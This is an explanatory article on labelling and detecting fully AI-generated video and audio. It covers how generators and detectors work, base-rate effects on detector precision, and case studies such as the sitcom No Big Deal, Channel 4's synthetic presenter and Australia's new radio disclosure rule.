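# Labelling and Detecting Fully AI-Generated Video and Audio, Including Television Comedy

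## What fully AI-generated media is and how it can be identified

Fully AI-generated media is video or audio whose pictures and sounds all come from generative models, even if people wrote the script or edited the result. A generative model, or generator, is software that has learned from existing recordings how to produce new video, images, speech or music from a text prompt, an image or another recording. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes how face swapping came first, followed by realistic still images and then coherent video made from a sentence or a picture. Producers now use such models to make songs, television presenters and whole comedy programmes without a camera, singer or actor. Viewers who know that a comedy's story is invented may not know that its performers are too.

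Several older techniques produce similar-looking media but pose a different detection problem. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) places altered media on a scale. At one end, colour grading and cropping change how a recording looks but not what it depicts. Object removal and background replacement change part of the scene. At the far end, face swaps, cloned voices and text-to-video generation can make a person appear to say or do things they never did. Although face swaps and fully generated scenes sit at the same end of this scale, they are quite different to detect. After a face swap, the body, the room and the camera movement are still recordings, and the join between old and new material can leave traces such as warped edges or bad blending. A cloned voice laid over a real interview leaves the pictures untouched. A fully generated scene contains no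 recorded material and so has no such join, which is one reason researchers treat detecting it as a separate task. Ma and colleagues, for example, excluded deepfake faces from their tests.

"Deepfake" is not a synonym for "fully AI-generated". Gazis and colleagues define a deepfake by its effect, a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. A face swap can be a deepfake even if most of its pixels were filmed, and a generated sitcom about people who don't exist may not be one.

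Ordinary visual effects also differ from fully AI-generated media because an animator who builds a dragon in modelling software directly decides its shape and movement, however much computing the final image takes. The news-industry standards body IPTC (2024) keeps a vocabulary for recording such differences in a file's metadata. The vocabulary has one term for media that a human creates with non-generative tools and others for media "created using", "edited using" or "including" generative AI.

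"Fully" is harder to define, because it describes where the pictures and sounds came from, but people can still contribute a great deal. C21Media's *AI-produced British sitcom No Big Deal launches on YouTube* describes that show, released in September 2026, as "produced wholly with AI, but written by a human". Selecting from the output also takes work. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing with Cinematic Language*, interviewed ten people who make video with generators, and one director among them reported spending an entire afternoon on variations of a single scene. Liu, Dontcheva and Li (2026), in *A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring*, write "generative video" because they think "AI-generated video" can imply that AI led the authorship.

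The first draft of the European Union's voluntary code on marking and labelling, which Diritto Bancario published as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), separated content made "without human authored authentic content" from AI-assisted content, such as a recording with a replaced face or voice. The independent experts who drafted the code dropped this distinction in the second draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The law firm Freshfields reports that the final code nevertheless offers an optional icon for fully generated content, alongside one for modified content and a basic one.

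The most workable test is probably whether any recorded picture or sound survives into the finished programme. This test sets authorship aside and is roughly what technical tools can check. It still leaves cases that are hard to classify. Some generators take a video as input, so an actor could perform a scene at home and have the software replace every pixel while keeping the gestures and pauses. The result would contain no filmed images, but the comic timing would be the actor's. Mixed productions are also common. In a survey of 34 filmmakers, *Map2Video* (2025) found that they used generators for compositing, background replacement and visual effects as well as for whole shots.

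### How a programme is assembled

Most recent video generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures. In training, software compresses a real clip into a smaller array of numbers, z₀, and mixes in random noise, ε. *Gen4U* (2026), a study of video models of this kind, gives the mixture at noise level t as

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t shrinks from near 1 (an almost clean clip) towards 0 (almost pure noise) as t grows. The model learns to reverse the mixing. To make a new clip, it starts from noise alone and removes a little at each step. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) describes the usual three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers which steer the process, the network that removes the noise, and a decoder that expands the result into frames. A producer can also supply a still picture as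 the first frame and let the model continue from it. Since the scene never took place in front of a camera, there is usually no original footage for a sceptic to find.

AI video generators produce short clips. Liu and colleagues report that clips from Google's Veo 3 last eight seconds, and *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the report on a generator that the Chinese company ByteDance released in February 2026, gives a range of 4 to 15 seconds. A 25-minute episode needs at least a hundred 15-second clips, and in practice makers generate many more because they discard a lot of them. Interviewees in a study by He and colleagues decided what a scene should convey, turned that into prompts and reference images, compared still keyframes, and picked one to animate. They then judged the clip and often repeated the process.

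Keeping a character's face the same from shot to shot takes effort. One creator Liu and colleagues observed typically spent three to five hours making still images of characters as references for the rest of the project, but the results drifted anyway. Another described the setting, character and tone again in every prompt because the video model retained nothing from the previous shot.

AI-generated video gets its sound in one of two ways. Many video models produce only pictures, so a separate model has to supply the speech and effects, and a further step has to synchronise them (*Vorch-Human*, 2026). Others, such as Seedance 2.0, generate picture and sound together. Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* that this second approach takes more than running two good models side by side. If picture and sound depend only on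 the same prompt and not on each other, nothing ensures that a footstep is heard when the foot lands. Viewers see the result as broken even when the picture and sound are each convincing on their own.

Finally, someone joins the shots in ordinary editing software, adds music and exports a new file. Liu and colleagues found that even a simple short video often passes through three to five tools. A finished episode may therefore contain the output of several generators, each with its own statistical traces. Gazis and colleagues note that blending, noise reduction and re-encoding at the end of production often hide the obvious traces.

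### Four ways to find out

Four kinds of evidence can indicate that a programme is AI-generated: a statement from its maker, a mark in the file, a detector's analysis of the content, or a person's own observation.

Makers usually disclose how a programme was made through a label that viewers or listeners can see or hear without special tools. Only the maker knows the full history of a production, including which scenes began as an actor's performance, so no other source can be as complete. But a label works only if the maker is willing to disclose this history and the label stays with the programme. Someone who sees a 20-second excerpt elsewhere will miss a notice in the opening titles. Makers may also exaggerate AI's role, because "Made entirely by AI" can be a selling point and outsiders have little means of checking the claim.

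A mark is a machine-readable sign in a file that it was made with AI. It may be metadata, such as Content Credentials, which are digitally signed records of how a file was made and edited, based on the open C2PA standard. It may also be a watermark, a signal embedded in the picture or sound that only software can read unless the maker intends people to see it. A mark works only if the generator's provider adds it, every later copy preserves it, and someone's software checks for it. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a file is not AI-generated, since the file may never have had one or may have lost it. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports that the final EU code states that no single method meets the legal requirements at present and asks for at least two layers of marking where necessary.

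A detector is software that infers from the content alone, without a mark, whether it was generated, so it needs no cooperation from the maker. Detectors are typically trained on many real and generated examples, and may learn differences between them that have nothing to do with generation. If the real examples are in one file format and the generated ones in another, a detector can score well by recognising the format. Ma and colleagues converted all their videos to a single compression standard to rule this out. A detector may also learn patterns specific to one generator and miss content from the next. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that no type of detector they tried worked consistently across generators, and that a simulation of sharing on social media made detection even harder.

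Otherwise, viewers must rely on visible or audible flaws. These are becoming rarer, though ByteDance still lists small deformations and lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers among the flaws of Seedance 2.0. An unlikely event can expose a fake news clip but doesn't help identify a generated sitcom. Viewers' confidence is also a poor guide. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), 973 people each judged 18 clips, half of them generated, and rated their certainty and how likely they were to share each one. Overconfidence was associated with the intention to share. Participants watched without sound, so the experiment didn't measure how much a badly synchronised voice would have helped them. Ma and colleagues describe a spreading "synthetic skepticism" in which viewers attribute suspicious but genuine footage to AI.

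Liang and colleagues found that videos which mislead people also tend to be difficult for detectors, so a careful viewer is less likely to catch what the software misses.

### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector normally gives each clip a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Recall is the share of generated clips that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real clips that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both and never reduces either, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

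AUC, short for area under the curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random generated item as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. AUC can vary greatly depending on which generator made the clips. Ma and colleagues trained a video classifier called MViTv2 on clips from the generator Open-Sora. Its AUC was 100% on other Open-Sora clips but 48.7% on clips from a different generator, Wan 2.1.

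Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real items judged correctly and the share of generated items judged correctly. For a yes-or-no judgement, chance is again 50%. Balanced accuracy is used because plain accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. If 500 of 10,000 clips are generated, a program that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

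None of these figures tells a viewer how far to trust a particular flag. For that one also needs the base rate, the share of generated clips in the collection. Take the same 10,000 clips and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 450 of the 500 generated clips. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 real ones, which is 475. Of its 925 flags, 48.6% are right, so a flagged clip is slightly more likely to be real than generated. With other base rates and the same detector, the sum comes out very differently:

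| Generated clips among 10,000 | Generated clips flagged | Real clips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 48.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The last column is the detector's precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of image detectors, gives the general formula. With base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F,

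precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The detector in the table has a balanced accuracy of 92.5% in every row, and its AUC would not change either. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) highlights this contrast between precision and measures such as AUC. A vendor can therefore quote an excellent AUC for a product even when most of its alerts will be false.

Two papers show the same effect. *Fusion Under Component Failure* calculates that in a collection with 1% generated images, nearly nine in ten alerts from a combination of detectors would be false. More than half the alerts from a single detector with a far lower false positive rate would be correct. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) does a similar calculation for student essays, using 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. About 16% of flags are correct when 1% of the essays are generated, and 95% are correct when half are.

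When few clips are AI-generated, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching the generated clips a detector misses. If 1% of clips are generated, the detector in the table would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of its current rate, for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. Perfect recall at the current false positive rate would raise precision only from 15.4% to 16.8%. The detector is much more useful for checking clips that viewers have already complained about, if perhaps half of those are generated, than for checking everything uploaded to a platform in a day.

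## No Big Deal, the AI-generated sitcom of 2026

*No Big Deal* is a British sitcom pilot that appeared on YouTube on 11 September 2026. It runs for 24 minutes and follows the staff of an investment firm, Janus, as they search hopelessly for the next billion-pound business idea. Andrew Dickinson, a former start-up investor, wrote the script. A British studio, ModeLabs.ai, used generative models to make the characters, their voices and the settings. The makers advertised their use of AI from the start, but their publicity is inconsistent about which parts a person made.

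### How Dickinson and ModeLabs made it

Dickinson planned to film the pilot conventionally but found that this would be "slow and prohibitively expensive", according to Perspective Media's *Sitcom produced entirely by AI is released on YouTube* (2026). ModeLabs was an unusual partner for a comedy writer, since it specialises in campaign visuals for online shops, fashion labels and lifestyle brands. An advertisement may need only a few seconds of polished footage, but a sitcom character has to talk, react and stay recognisable for minutes at a time, which is much harder to produce with software that makes short clips.

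Dickinson said the writing and production teams planned every shot, camera movement and line reading, then repeatedly refined and remade them. The script went through more than 65 rewrites. Late rewriting is expensive on a filmed comedy because the actors and crew have to come back. With a generator, a new line requires only a new clip, so a writer can keep changing a joke after seeing it performed. Dickinson did not say how large his changes were, and many of the rewrites could have been small. The launch statements that Perspective Media carried also leave out the names of the generators, the budget and the number of discarded clips, so it is hard to judge how much of the result came from people choosing between versions.

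Dickinson also wrote the original music, according to the launch release quoted in Token Runner's *The All-AI Sitcom* (2026), but it is unclear from the credit who or what played it. If musicians recorded the score, the finished episode contains some recorded sound and *No Big Deal* narrowly fails the strictest test of "fully AI-generated", which it would pass if Dickinson gave his tunes to a music generator. Real instruments underneath synthetic speech could also cause a detector to misclassify the soundtrack as a whole.

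### The billing and the writing credit

ModeLabs calls the show the "World's First AI Sitcom" on its website. Token Runner quotes the page as promising "No actors. No cameras. No film crew" and describing a sitcom "written, produced and performed entirely using AI". The word "written" is hard to reconcile with the launch release, which credits the script to Dickinson. The two statements could both be true if he used a chatbot for some of the drafting, but nothing he said at the launch suggests that he did. It seems more likely that ModeLabs exaggerated on a page that also advertises the studio to future clients.

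Journalists mostly distinguished the show's writing from its production. Chortle's *AI ruins comedy* (2026), for example, reports the claim that *No Big Deal* is the first sitcom produced by AI and written by a human. But "produced" is ambiguous. A television producer raises money, hires people and makes decisions, and people evidently did much of that here. Readers could also take "produced entirely by AI" to mean that AI wrote the jokes.

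The word "first" also needs qualifying, because *Nothing, Forever*, an endless imitation of the American sitcom *Seinfeld*, was already running on the streaming site Twitch in early 2023. *Seinfeld's Twitch Moment* recounts that the show was fully automated, including its dialogue, and that Twitch banned it when some of that dialogue broke the site's rules. The phrase "AI sitcom" fits both shows but doesn't distinguish their levels of editorial control. No writer reads the lines in a stream like *Nothing, Forever* before the audience hears them, whereas Dickinson had more than 65 opportunities to cut a line and is responsible for everything his characters say.

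A claim of AI authorship can also be false. In January 2024 the comedy podcast *Dudesy*, which presented itself as written and controlled by an AI, released an hour-long stand-up special on YouTube in the cloned voice of the late American comedian George Carlin. The podcast claimed that an AI trained on Carlin's back catalogue had also written the material. Kyle Orland, a journalist at Ars Technica, investigated and found reasons to doubt this, and the software developer Simon Willison agreed. *Dudesy* had been using the same premise since early 2022, before any language model could write a well-crafted joke, and the special had a more elaborate structure than anything Willison had seen from GPT-4, a leading model at the time. After Carlin's estate sued, a spokesperson for the podcast told the *New York Times* that one of its hosts, Chad Kultgen, had written the entire special.

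The voice was still synthetic. A detector for cloned speech could have flagged the recording correctly, and the result would have seemed to support a false story about the script. Willison thought people believed the story because they had watched AI improve so quickly. His argument from the quality of the jokes would be less persuasive today, as language models have become much better writers. An outsider would probably need drafts, working files or an admission like the one from *Dudesy* to determine whether AI wrote a new special.

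### What viewers could know

ModeLabs and Dickinson disclosed in their launch publicity that they had used AI, and ModeLabs mentioned AI in the title of its web page. The video's YouTube description also mentions that Dickinson worked with an AI production studio, according to Pearl's (2026) review for the technology site Gizmodo, *British Sitcom Episode Is Fully AI-Generated, Sucks*.

Whether the video carries YouTube's own AI label is unconfirmed. YouTube has a rule on when creators must disclose realistic AI content, but neither Pearl nor Bennett (2026), in *No Big Deal*, a review for the comedy site Chortle, mentions a label, although both embedded the video. They don't describe any wording in the episode's credits either. The confirmed disclosures therefore all sit beside the programme. Someone who watches it full-screen, or finds a copied scene on another site, could miss every one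 of them. (Whether European Union law requires a label on a sitcom like this is a separate question, since the law treats fiction more lightly.)

Most people who watched the episode probably knew it was made with AI. Token Runner reports about 630 views two days after release and 30,550 by 28 October. The reviews came out between those dates and mentioned the use of AI in their headlines or opening lines, so anyone who followed a link from one had already read about it.

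The channel's promotional clips are a bigger worry. Its 14 Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical videos, had 26,562 views in total by the same date, or 47% of the combined views for the clips and the episode. People usually come across Shorts while scrolling, without an article to explain them. A notice on the full episode would not reach these viewers unless ModeLabs and Dickinson repeated it on each clip, and whether they did is also unconfirmed.

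### What gave it away

Bennett and Pearl described flaws in the pictures and voices, as did a third reviewer, West-Knights, in the *Prospect* article *AI television is here. And it sucks*. Some of these flaws are much weaker evidence of AI generation than others, because a filmed comedy could easily have them too.

| Flaw | Who noticed it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless words on a shop sign; a name tag that keeps changing | Bennett | Very few, unless it is a deliberate joke |
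| Odd cuts and continuity errors | Bennett | Careless filming or editing |
| Unnaturally smooth or waxy faces | West-Knights, Pearl | Heavy make-up or a beauty filter |
| Flat or otherwise poor line delivery | All three | Weak acting or direction |
| An accent, possibly French, too warped to place | West-Knights | An actor who can't do the accent |
| Large, bland, underfurnished offices and pubs | West-Knights | A small budget |

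The strongest evidence comes from a supermarket scene. Bennett noticed a sign at the deli counter that begins "Well bhak sam pïlne for yow" and a trainee whose name tag reads Phlas, Rvolk, Whag, Romly or Cacn at different moments. A props department might misspell a sign, but it wouldn't print five nonsense names for one character. The changing tag also fits video generators' trouble keeping details the same from shot to shot. But such errors are among the easiest to remove, because an editor could blur the tag or paste ordinary lettering over the sign.

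Bennett, Pearl and West-Knights all knew that the show was AI-generated before they described it, so we can't tell from their reviews whether they would have noticed unprompted. A critic who expects synthetic actors will look closely at their skin, and may blame software for a lifeless line that they would otherwise blame on the actor. There is some sign that viewers could be fooled, at least briefly. Bennett called the show "relatively slick by current AI standards", and Pearl admitted that it could feel like a sitcom for a few scattered seconds, though he credited its familiar conventions rather than the technology. A fairer test would be to mix short scenes from *No Big Deal* with scenes from cheaply filmed comedies and show them to people who had not heard of any of the shows.

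Dickinson wrote the script, so the complaints about it are separate from those about the AI. Bennett disliked the constant crude jokes, the badly written women and the selfish hero, whose hit-and-run is meant to be funny. Pearl found the characters dull and the plot dependent on coincidences, such as the hero running over a man he had annoyed on a train earlier in the episode. West-Knights, however, thought the script would sound passable from real actors and enjoyed some of the jokes, including a businessman's pitch for "skirtains", curtains that double as a skirt.

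The reviewers disagreed about the script but all disliked the performances, which suggests that the generated acting was the more consistent problem. But in comedy it is hard to judge the script separately from the performance. Bennett complained that the avatars' timing ruined what little humour he could find in the script, and poor delivery can easily make a good joke seem bad. One cheap way to separate the two would be to have actors read the same script aloud to an audience.

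### Is it like CGI?

Dan Hawthorne of ModeLabs made the case for the show in the launch release, before the reviews appeared. "Nobody questions whether the CGI in a Marvel film is 'cheating'," he said. He argued that people judge entertainment by how it makes them feel and that AI was "simply the production technology" behind an ambitious independent comedy.

This argument has some merit. Audiences have long accepted images that weren't filmed or photographed. If Dickinson really couldn't afford a filmed pilot, the alternative may have been no pilot, in which case the show took no work from actors. Even Bennett, who gave it one star out of five, could imagine AI helping to make a test reel or animate a cartoon.

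The comparison is weaker for acting. Visual effects in a Marvel film usually surround human performers, and an actor often supplies the movements of a digital character, but *No Big Deal* has no performers. ModeLabs also weakened Hawthorne's argument that AI is simply a production technology by putting "No actors" on the poster, which presented the lack of performers as a selling point.

Token Runner reports that performers' unions have not commented on *No Big Deal* specifically, but they have objected to similar work. In September 2025 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA criticised Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress", as a case of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work". The union was objecting both that AI companies trained their models on performers' work without permission or payment, and that the resulting characters compete with those performers. Hawthorne's comparison doesn't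 answer either objection. Assessing the first would require knowing what the generators behind *No Big Deal* were trained on, which the launch statements don't cover. The second looks weak for a single pilot that its writer couldn't afford to film, but it becomes stronger if producers who could pay a cast start using the same tools.

Equity, the British performers' union, said on 25 September 2026 that it was close to securing an industry agreement that would give film and television performers rights to transparency, consent and payment, and commit the industry to "strongly prefer human performance". Token Runner found no signed deal on the union's news pages up to 27 October. West-Knights says union protections are keeping most AI actors off conventional television for now. But such agreements mainly bind the companies that sign them, so a writer with a YouTube channel can avoid them. She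 also says AI is already replacing actors in microdramas, which are short serials for phones in an industry worth roughly $1.3 billion.

Hawthorne judges a show by how it makes people feel. Some viewers will feel differently about a performance once they know that no person gave it, so that standard is a reason to tell them the show is AI-generated, though none of this settles whether people should make AI sitcoms.

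### Satire with real faces, and talking fruit

The characters in *No Big Deal* are invented, but satire often targets real people, and generators can now put them on screen. Zvezda, a television channel run by Russia's Ministry of Defence, airs *PolitStacker*, a weekly satire show with synthetic versions of foreign leaders. 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show* describes Emmanuel Macron in hair curlers and Ursula von der Leyen singing a Soviet-era pop song in a factory. In a fake interview, Donald Trump proposes to end the war in Ukraine by building a Moscow casino with golden toilets. The host, "Natasha", is an avatar modelled on the Russian journalist Nataliya Metlina.

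Zvezda advertises the show as AI-made, claiming that the AI itself selects and comments on the news and adding that the editors may not share its opinions. It is unclear how much of this is true. Kalev Leetaru, the data scientist who found the show in a television archive, added the caveat "if they are using AI to the degree that they say they are". The *Dudesy* episode also justifies caution, and a state broadcaster has an extra motive to exaggerate the AI's role, because it can attribute an insult to the software.

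The advertisement also shows how a prominent disclosure can omit the important fact. A viewer who learns that AI chose the topics and wrote the commentary could still assume that the clips of politicians are genuine recordings. The curlers and golden toilets make that mistake unlikely over a full 40-minute episode, but it is easier to make with a short excerpt in which Trump only talks about the war.

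At the other extreme, West-Knights mentions a hugely popular TikTok series in the style of the dating show *Love Island*, whose contestants are human-fruit hybrids. Viewers know without a label that these creatures don't exist, but they can't necessarily tell whether an animator drew them or a generator made them, or whether actors supplied the voices. A label on this kind of show would mainly help people who care whether artists and actors did the work, and would do little to prevent deception about real events.

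### What a label for comedy should say

A useful label for comedy would state which parts AI generated and whether the programme imitates real people. An "AI-generated" notice alone would apply equally to *No Big Deal*, the Carlin special and *PolitStacker*, even though their viewers need to know different things.

The first of these has to cover the script, faces, voices, music and acting separately, since any of them can come from a person while the rest do not. For example, Fox Nation, an American streaming service, describes its documentary series *Houdini: Back from the Dead* as relying "entirely on AI-generated imagery", but actors played the main characters and software changed their appearance. A viewer could reasonably take that description to mean "No actors".

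For the comedies discussed here, short labels might read as follows:

| Programme | Possible label |
|---|---|
| *No Big Deal* | Written by Andrew Dickinson. AI generated the pictures and voices. The characters are fictional. |
| The Carlin special | Written by Chad Kultgen. This is an AI imitation of George Carlin's voice. He never performed this material. |
| *Nothing, Forever* | AI writes this dialogue as you watch. Nobody checks it first. |
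| *PolitStacker* | AI generated these images of real politicians. They did not say or do these things. |

The makers would have to supply most of this information, and some of it takes effort to establish. For example, a generated face can resemble a real person by accident, so ModeLabs would need to check its cast before promising that everyone in it is fictional. Details about the writing and music could go in the credits or the video description, where interested viewers can find them. A statement that a real person never said these words should stay on screen throughout the imitation, because some people may see only an excerpt.

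## Channel 4's AI presenter and the disclosure norms of broadcasters

A writer who puts a sitcom on YouTube can largely decide what to tell viewers about AI. Broadcasters must follow codes enforced by a regulator, and many have also published AI principles. Two cases from 2025 show how much discretion those rules left broadcasters over disclosure. A British documentary revealed only in its closing moments that its presenter was synthetic, and a Sydney radio station used a synthetic host for about six months without telling listeners.

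### The Dispatches presenter

At 8pm on 20 October 2025, the British public service broadcaster Channel 4 showed *Will AI Take My Job?*, an hour-long film in its current affairs series *Dispatches*. In the film, people competed against AI at tasks in medicine, law, fashion and music. A presenter, whom Boston 25 News names as Aisha Gaban, narrated and seemed to report from several locations. At the end she told viewers that AI would take some people's jobs, perhaps even those of "TV presenters like me", and then said, "Because I'm not real." She added that she had never been on location and that AI had generated her image and voice.

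Seraphinne Vallora, an AI fashion brand, created the presenter from prompts for Kalel Productions, which made the film. Channel 4 announced that her face, voice and movements all came from AI, "without a single frame of real-world filming". That description covers only the presenter. The contests were described as real-world tests, so the hour-long film evidently mixed generated and recorded material. A detector that gave the whole film a single score might well have missed the generated presenter.

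Adam Vandermark, the commissioning editor, joked about whether AI could do the work of an investigative journalist. The film showed that a producer could do without a human presenter, but it didn't test Vandermark's question, because a human producer-director and executive producer were in charge and AI supplied only the presenter. Nick Parnes, Kalel's chief executive, said that finishing the AI presenter in time had been "nail-biting", but that such presenters were becoming more economical every week, which was "maybe not so good for people's careers".

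The other objection is that Channel 4 misled its own viewers, who trust that a reporter in a factual series has been where she appears to be. Louisa Compton, the channel's head of news and current affairs, said the stunt was a reminder of how easily AI can "hoodwink audiences", who cannot check what they see. She also said Channel 4 would not make a habit of using AI presenters.

It is unclear how many viewers the presenter fooled. According to TheWrap's *AI News Anchor Hosts UK Channel 4 Special on AI Taking Jobs*, viewers found her narration convincing, but some noticed blurring around her mouth and several guessed on X that she was AI-generated before the reveal. Social media posts can't show what share of the audience noticed, since people who suspected nothing had no reason to post. Channel 4 could have found out by surveying a sample of viewers just before the reveal.

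### Does a last-minute reveal count as disclosure?

Channel 4 said the film "complies fully" with its editorial guidelines, including a commitment to tell audiences when it uses AI. It added that the closing reveal "ensures viewers understand the purpose of the stunt".

Disclosure lets people decide, while they are watching, how far to trust a programme and whether to carry on. It also stops them from going away with a false belief. A reveal in the last minute comes too late to help with those decisions, but this one corrected false beliefs very well for anyone still watching, because the presenter said plainly that her face, her voice and her trips to the locations were all fake. Few viewers would have learned as much from a line in the credits.

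Someone who switched off at 8.40 saw no disclosure, so "ensures" is too strong. The *Dispatches* account on X posted that viewers "were kept in the dark until the very end", and press coverage followed, but a broadcaster can't rely on people who switched off early seeing either. The harm depends on what those viewers wrongly believed. If the film's facts about jobs were correct, hearing them from a synthetic presenter did little harm. It would have been much worse if she had claimed to witness something that nobody else saw.

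The best defence of the late reveal is that an announcement at the start would have spoiled the demonstration, because viewers would have looked for flaws. But Channel 4 could have opened with "One person in this programme is AI-generated, and we will tell you who at the end". This would have warned the early leavers and kept the puzzle. It would also have made the audience more suspicious and the demonstration less striking, so I think the choice was defensible for a single film about deception. It would not be for a regular series. (European Union law is stricter in principle, as it generally requires disclosure by the time of first exposure.)

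The film probably complied with Channel 4's published principles, mainly because they require so little. In the principles, released in May, five months before the broadcast, Channel 4 (2025) promises to "keep people informed of how we use AI" and to share its use of AI "clearly and purposefully". It doesn't specify which uses it will disclose, when or in what form, or whether it will treat comedy and drama differently from news. It also says it is "transparently" trialling AI to disguise anonymous interviewees and reconstruct events, but gives no details.

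Alex Mahon, then Channel 4's outgoing chief executive, described the principles more strictly on LinkedIn. Her summary, reported in Advanced Television's *Channel 4 sets out AI principles*, included a promise not to use AI to "mislead, discriminate, or erode trust". *Dispatches* deliberately misled its viewers for most of an hour. Channel 4 could reply that it should be judged by what viewers believed at the end, but that again leaves out anyone who had stopped watching before then.

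### Thy, the synthetic radio host

CADA, a Sydney station owned by the Australian Radio Network (ARN), played four hours of hip-hop every weekday on its show *Workdays with Thy*. The trade site radioinfo reported in April 2025 that Thy was a real employee in ARN's finance department but did not present the show. ARN had cloned her voice with software from ElevenLabs. The station's website used her real name and photograph, so looking her up would have seemed to confirm that she was the host. As far as is known, nobody at CADA planned to reveal on air that the voice was cloned.

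Stephanie Coombes, who writes the radio newsletter The Carpet, had asked in a blog post why Thy had no surname or biography. According to The Independent, a comparison of clips then found that "old school" sounded identical in different shows. This suggested that the voice was AI-generated but did not prove it, since a station can also replay a phrase that a human presenter recorded once. The *Australian Financial Review* eventually got the story confirmed. In The Carpet's *Radio’s Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, Coombes writes that other outlets had tried to confirm it and that ARN had done "a good job obfuscating the truth".

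Sources disagree about who wrote Thy's lines. According to radioinfo, AI generated the content as well as the voice. Coombes says a person had to write every sentence before the software could speak it, but she seems to be inferring this from how text-to-speech works, and a language model could have written the sentences. She also doubts that ARN saved much money. A casual presenter would have cost about $35,000 a year, and she suspects the ElevenLabs contract cost about the same.

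ARN replied that it had been "trialling AI audio tools", as broadcasters were doing globally, and that the trial had reinforced the "unique value that personalities bring". In its statement, ARN didn't explain why it had kept the trial from listeners. Fayed Tohme, who led the project, had been more open. He wrote "No mic, no studio, just code and vibes" in a LinkedIn post that he later deleted.

ElevenLabs responded that the employee had consented to the use of her voice (Lee, 2025, *ARN's AI voice creator speaks out on 'presenter' Thy*). Her consent matters, but it doesn't excuse deceiving listeners. ElevenLabs' own usage policy requires organisations that run "AI agents" on its services to tell users that they are interacting with AI. ARN could argue that this doesn't apply because radio listeners don't interact with the show.

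Some critics were angry about more than the lack of disclosure. Coombes notes that Thy was the only Asian broadcaster on ARN's major stations, and the presenter and voice actor Teresa Lim called the use of her "tokenistic and exploitative". By hiding that Thy was a clone, ARN could appear to have given an Asian woman a presenting job when it hadn't. ARN had also recently made dozens of people redundant, and radioinfo found that staff feared clones would replace them too.

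### Australia's rule for synthetic hosts

ARN was not required to tell listeners about Thy, and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), was not publicly asking for such a requirement. When ACMA (2025) listed its concerns about the commercial radio code that April, it mentioned generative AI only as a source of misinformation that stations might repeat.

The position changed within a year. ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026) announced a code that took effect on 1 July 2026. In Australia, the industry drafts such codes and ACMA decides whether to register them. Commercial Radio & Audio (CRA), which drafted this one, calls its disclosure rule the first mandatory AI transparency provision for broadcast content in Australia.

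Stations must tell their audience when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled programme or a news broadcast. Dudley-Nicholson, in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*, reports that they can do so during an episode, on their website or on social media. The duty doesn't cover weather and traffic updates, advertisements, music or streaming.

The rule is weak on where the disclosure must appear. CADA could bring Thy back and comply by putting a sentence on its website, which somebody listening in a car would never see. The trigger is also narrow, since a one-off special with a synthetic host would seem to fall outside it unless it counted as news. Comedy has no general exemption, so a weekly comedy show with a synthetic host would need a disclosure. A radio sitcom with a synthetic cast probably wouldn't, because actors in a sitcom don't host it.

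The streaming gap exists because ACMA's power to register codes doesn't extend to online services. It affects many people. In a survey ACMA cites, 31% of Australians aged 25 to 54 had listened to broadcast radio online in a given week in 2024, up from 15% in 2021. ACMA chair Nerida O'Loughlin has asked stations to apply the safeguards to on-demand streaming voluntarily and warned that new regulation may follow if they don't.

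Simon Kennedy, president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, said the rule was "not close to good enough" and that consumers should know whenever they are not listening to a human. ACMA has a more modest aim. Its chief AI officer, Samantha Yorke, told ABC radio that stations may still use synthetic hosts if they disclose them, and that ACMA would like the other industries it regulates to do the same.

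### What British broadcasters must do

Britain has no equivalent rule. In April 2023 Ofcom, the British regulator, told broadcasters in its note *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming* that it was "confident" its existing Broadcasting Code would protect audiences. It cited the rules on harm and offence, which cover misleading material, and those on accuracy in news, fairness and privacy. It advised broadcasters to consider whether their compliance checks needed to change but did not ask them to label anything.

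Ofcom (2026) kept to this approach in its June strategy, which states that it regulates outcomes rather than technologies. Broadcasters can therefore use AI without seeking Ofcom's approval. Ofcom had already questioned traditional studios and AI-native production houses. The risks it identified include reduced trust in news and problems in live programmes. It said only that shared standards might "eventually potentially" follow.

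The rule in the Code most relevant to a synthetic presenter is that factual programmes must not materially mislead the audience. Advanced Television reports that in October 2025 Ofcom found that the BBC documentary *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone* had breached this rule. The film had not told viewers that its child narrator's father was an official in Gaza's Hamas-run government. The narrator was a real boy, so an AI label would have been irrelevant. The omission was material because viewers could have used the missing fact to judge his account.

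*Dispatches* would probably meet that standard. The film eventually revealed that its presenter was synthetic, and its findings about work didn't rest on anything she claimed to have seen. The case would be much harder without that disclosure.

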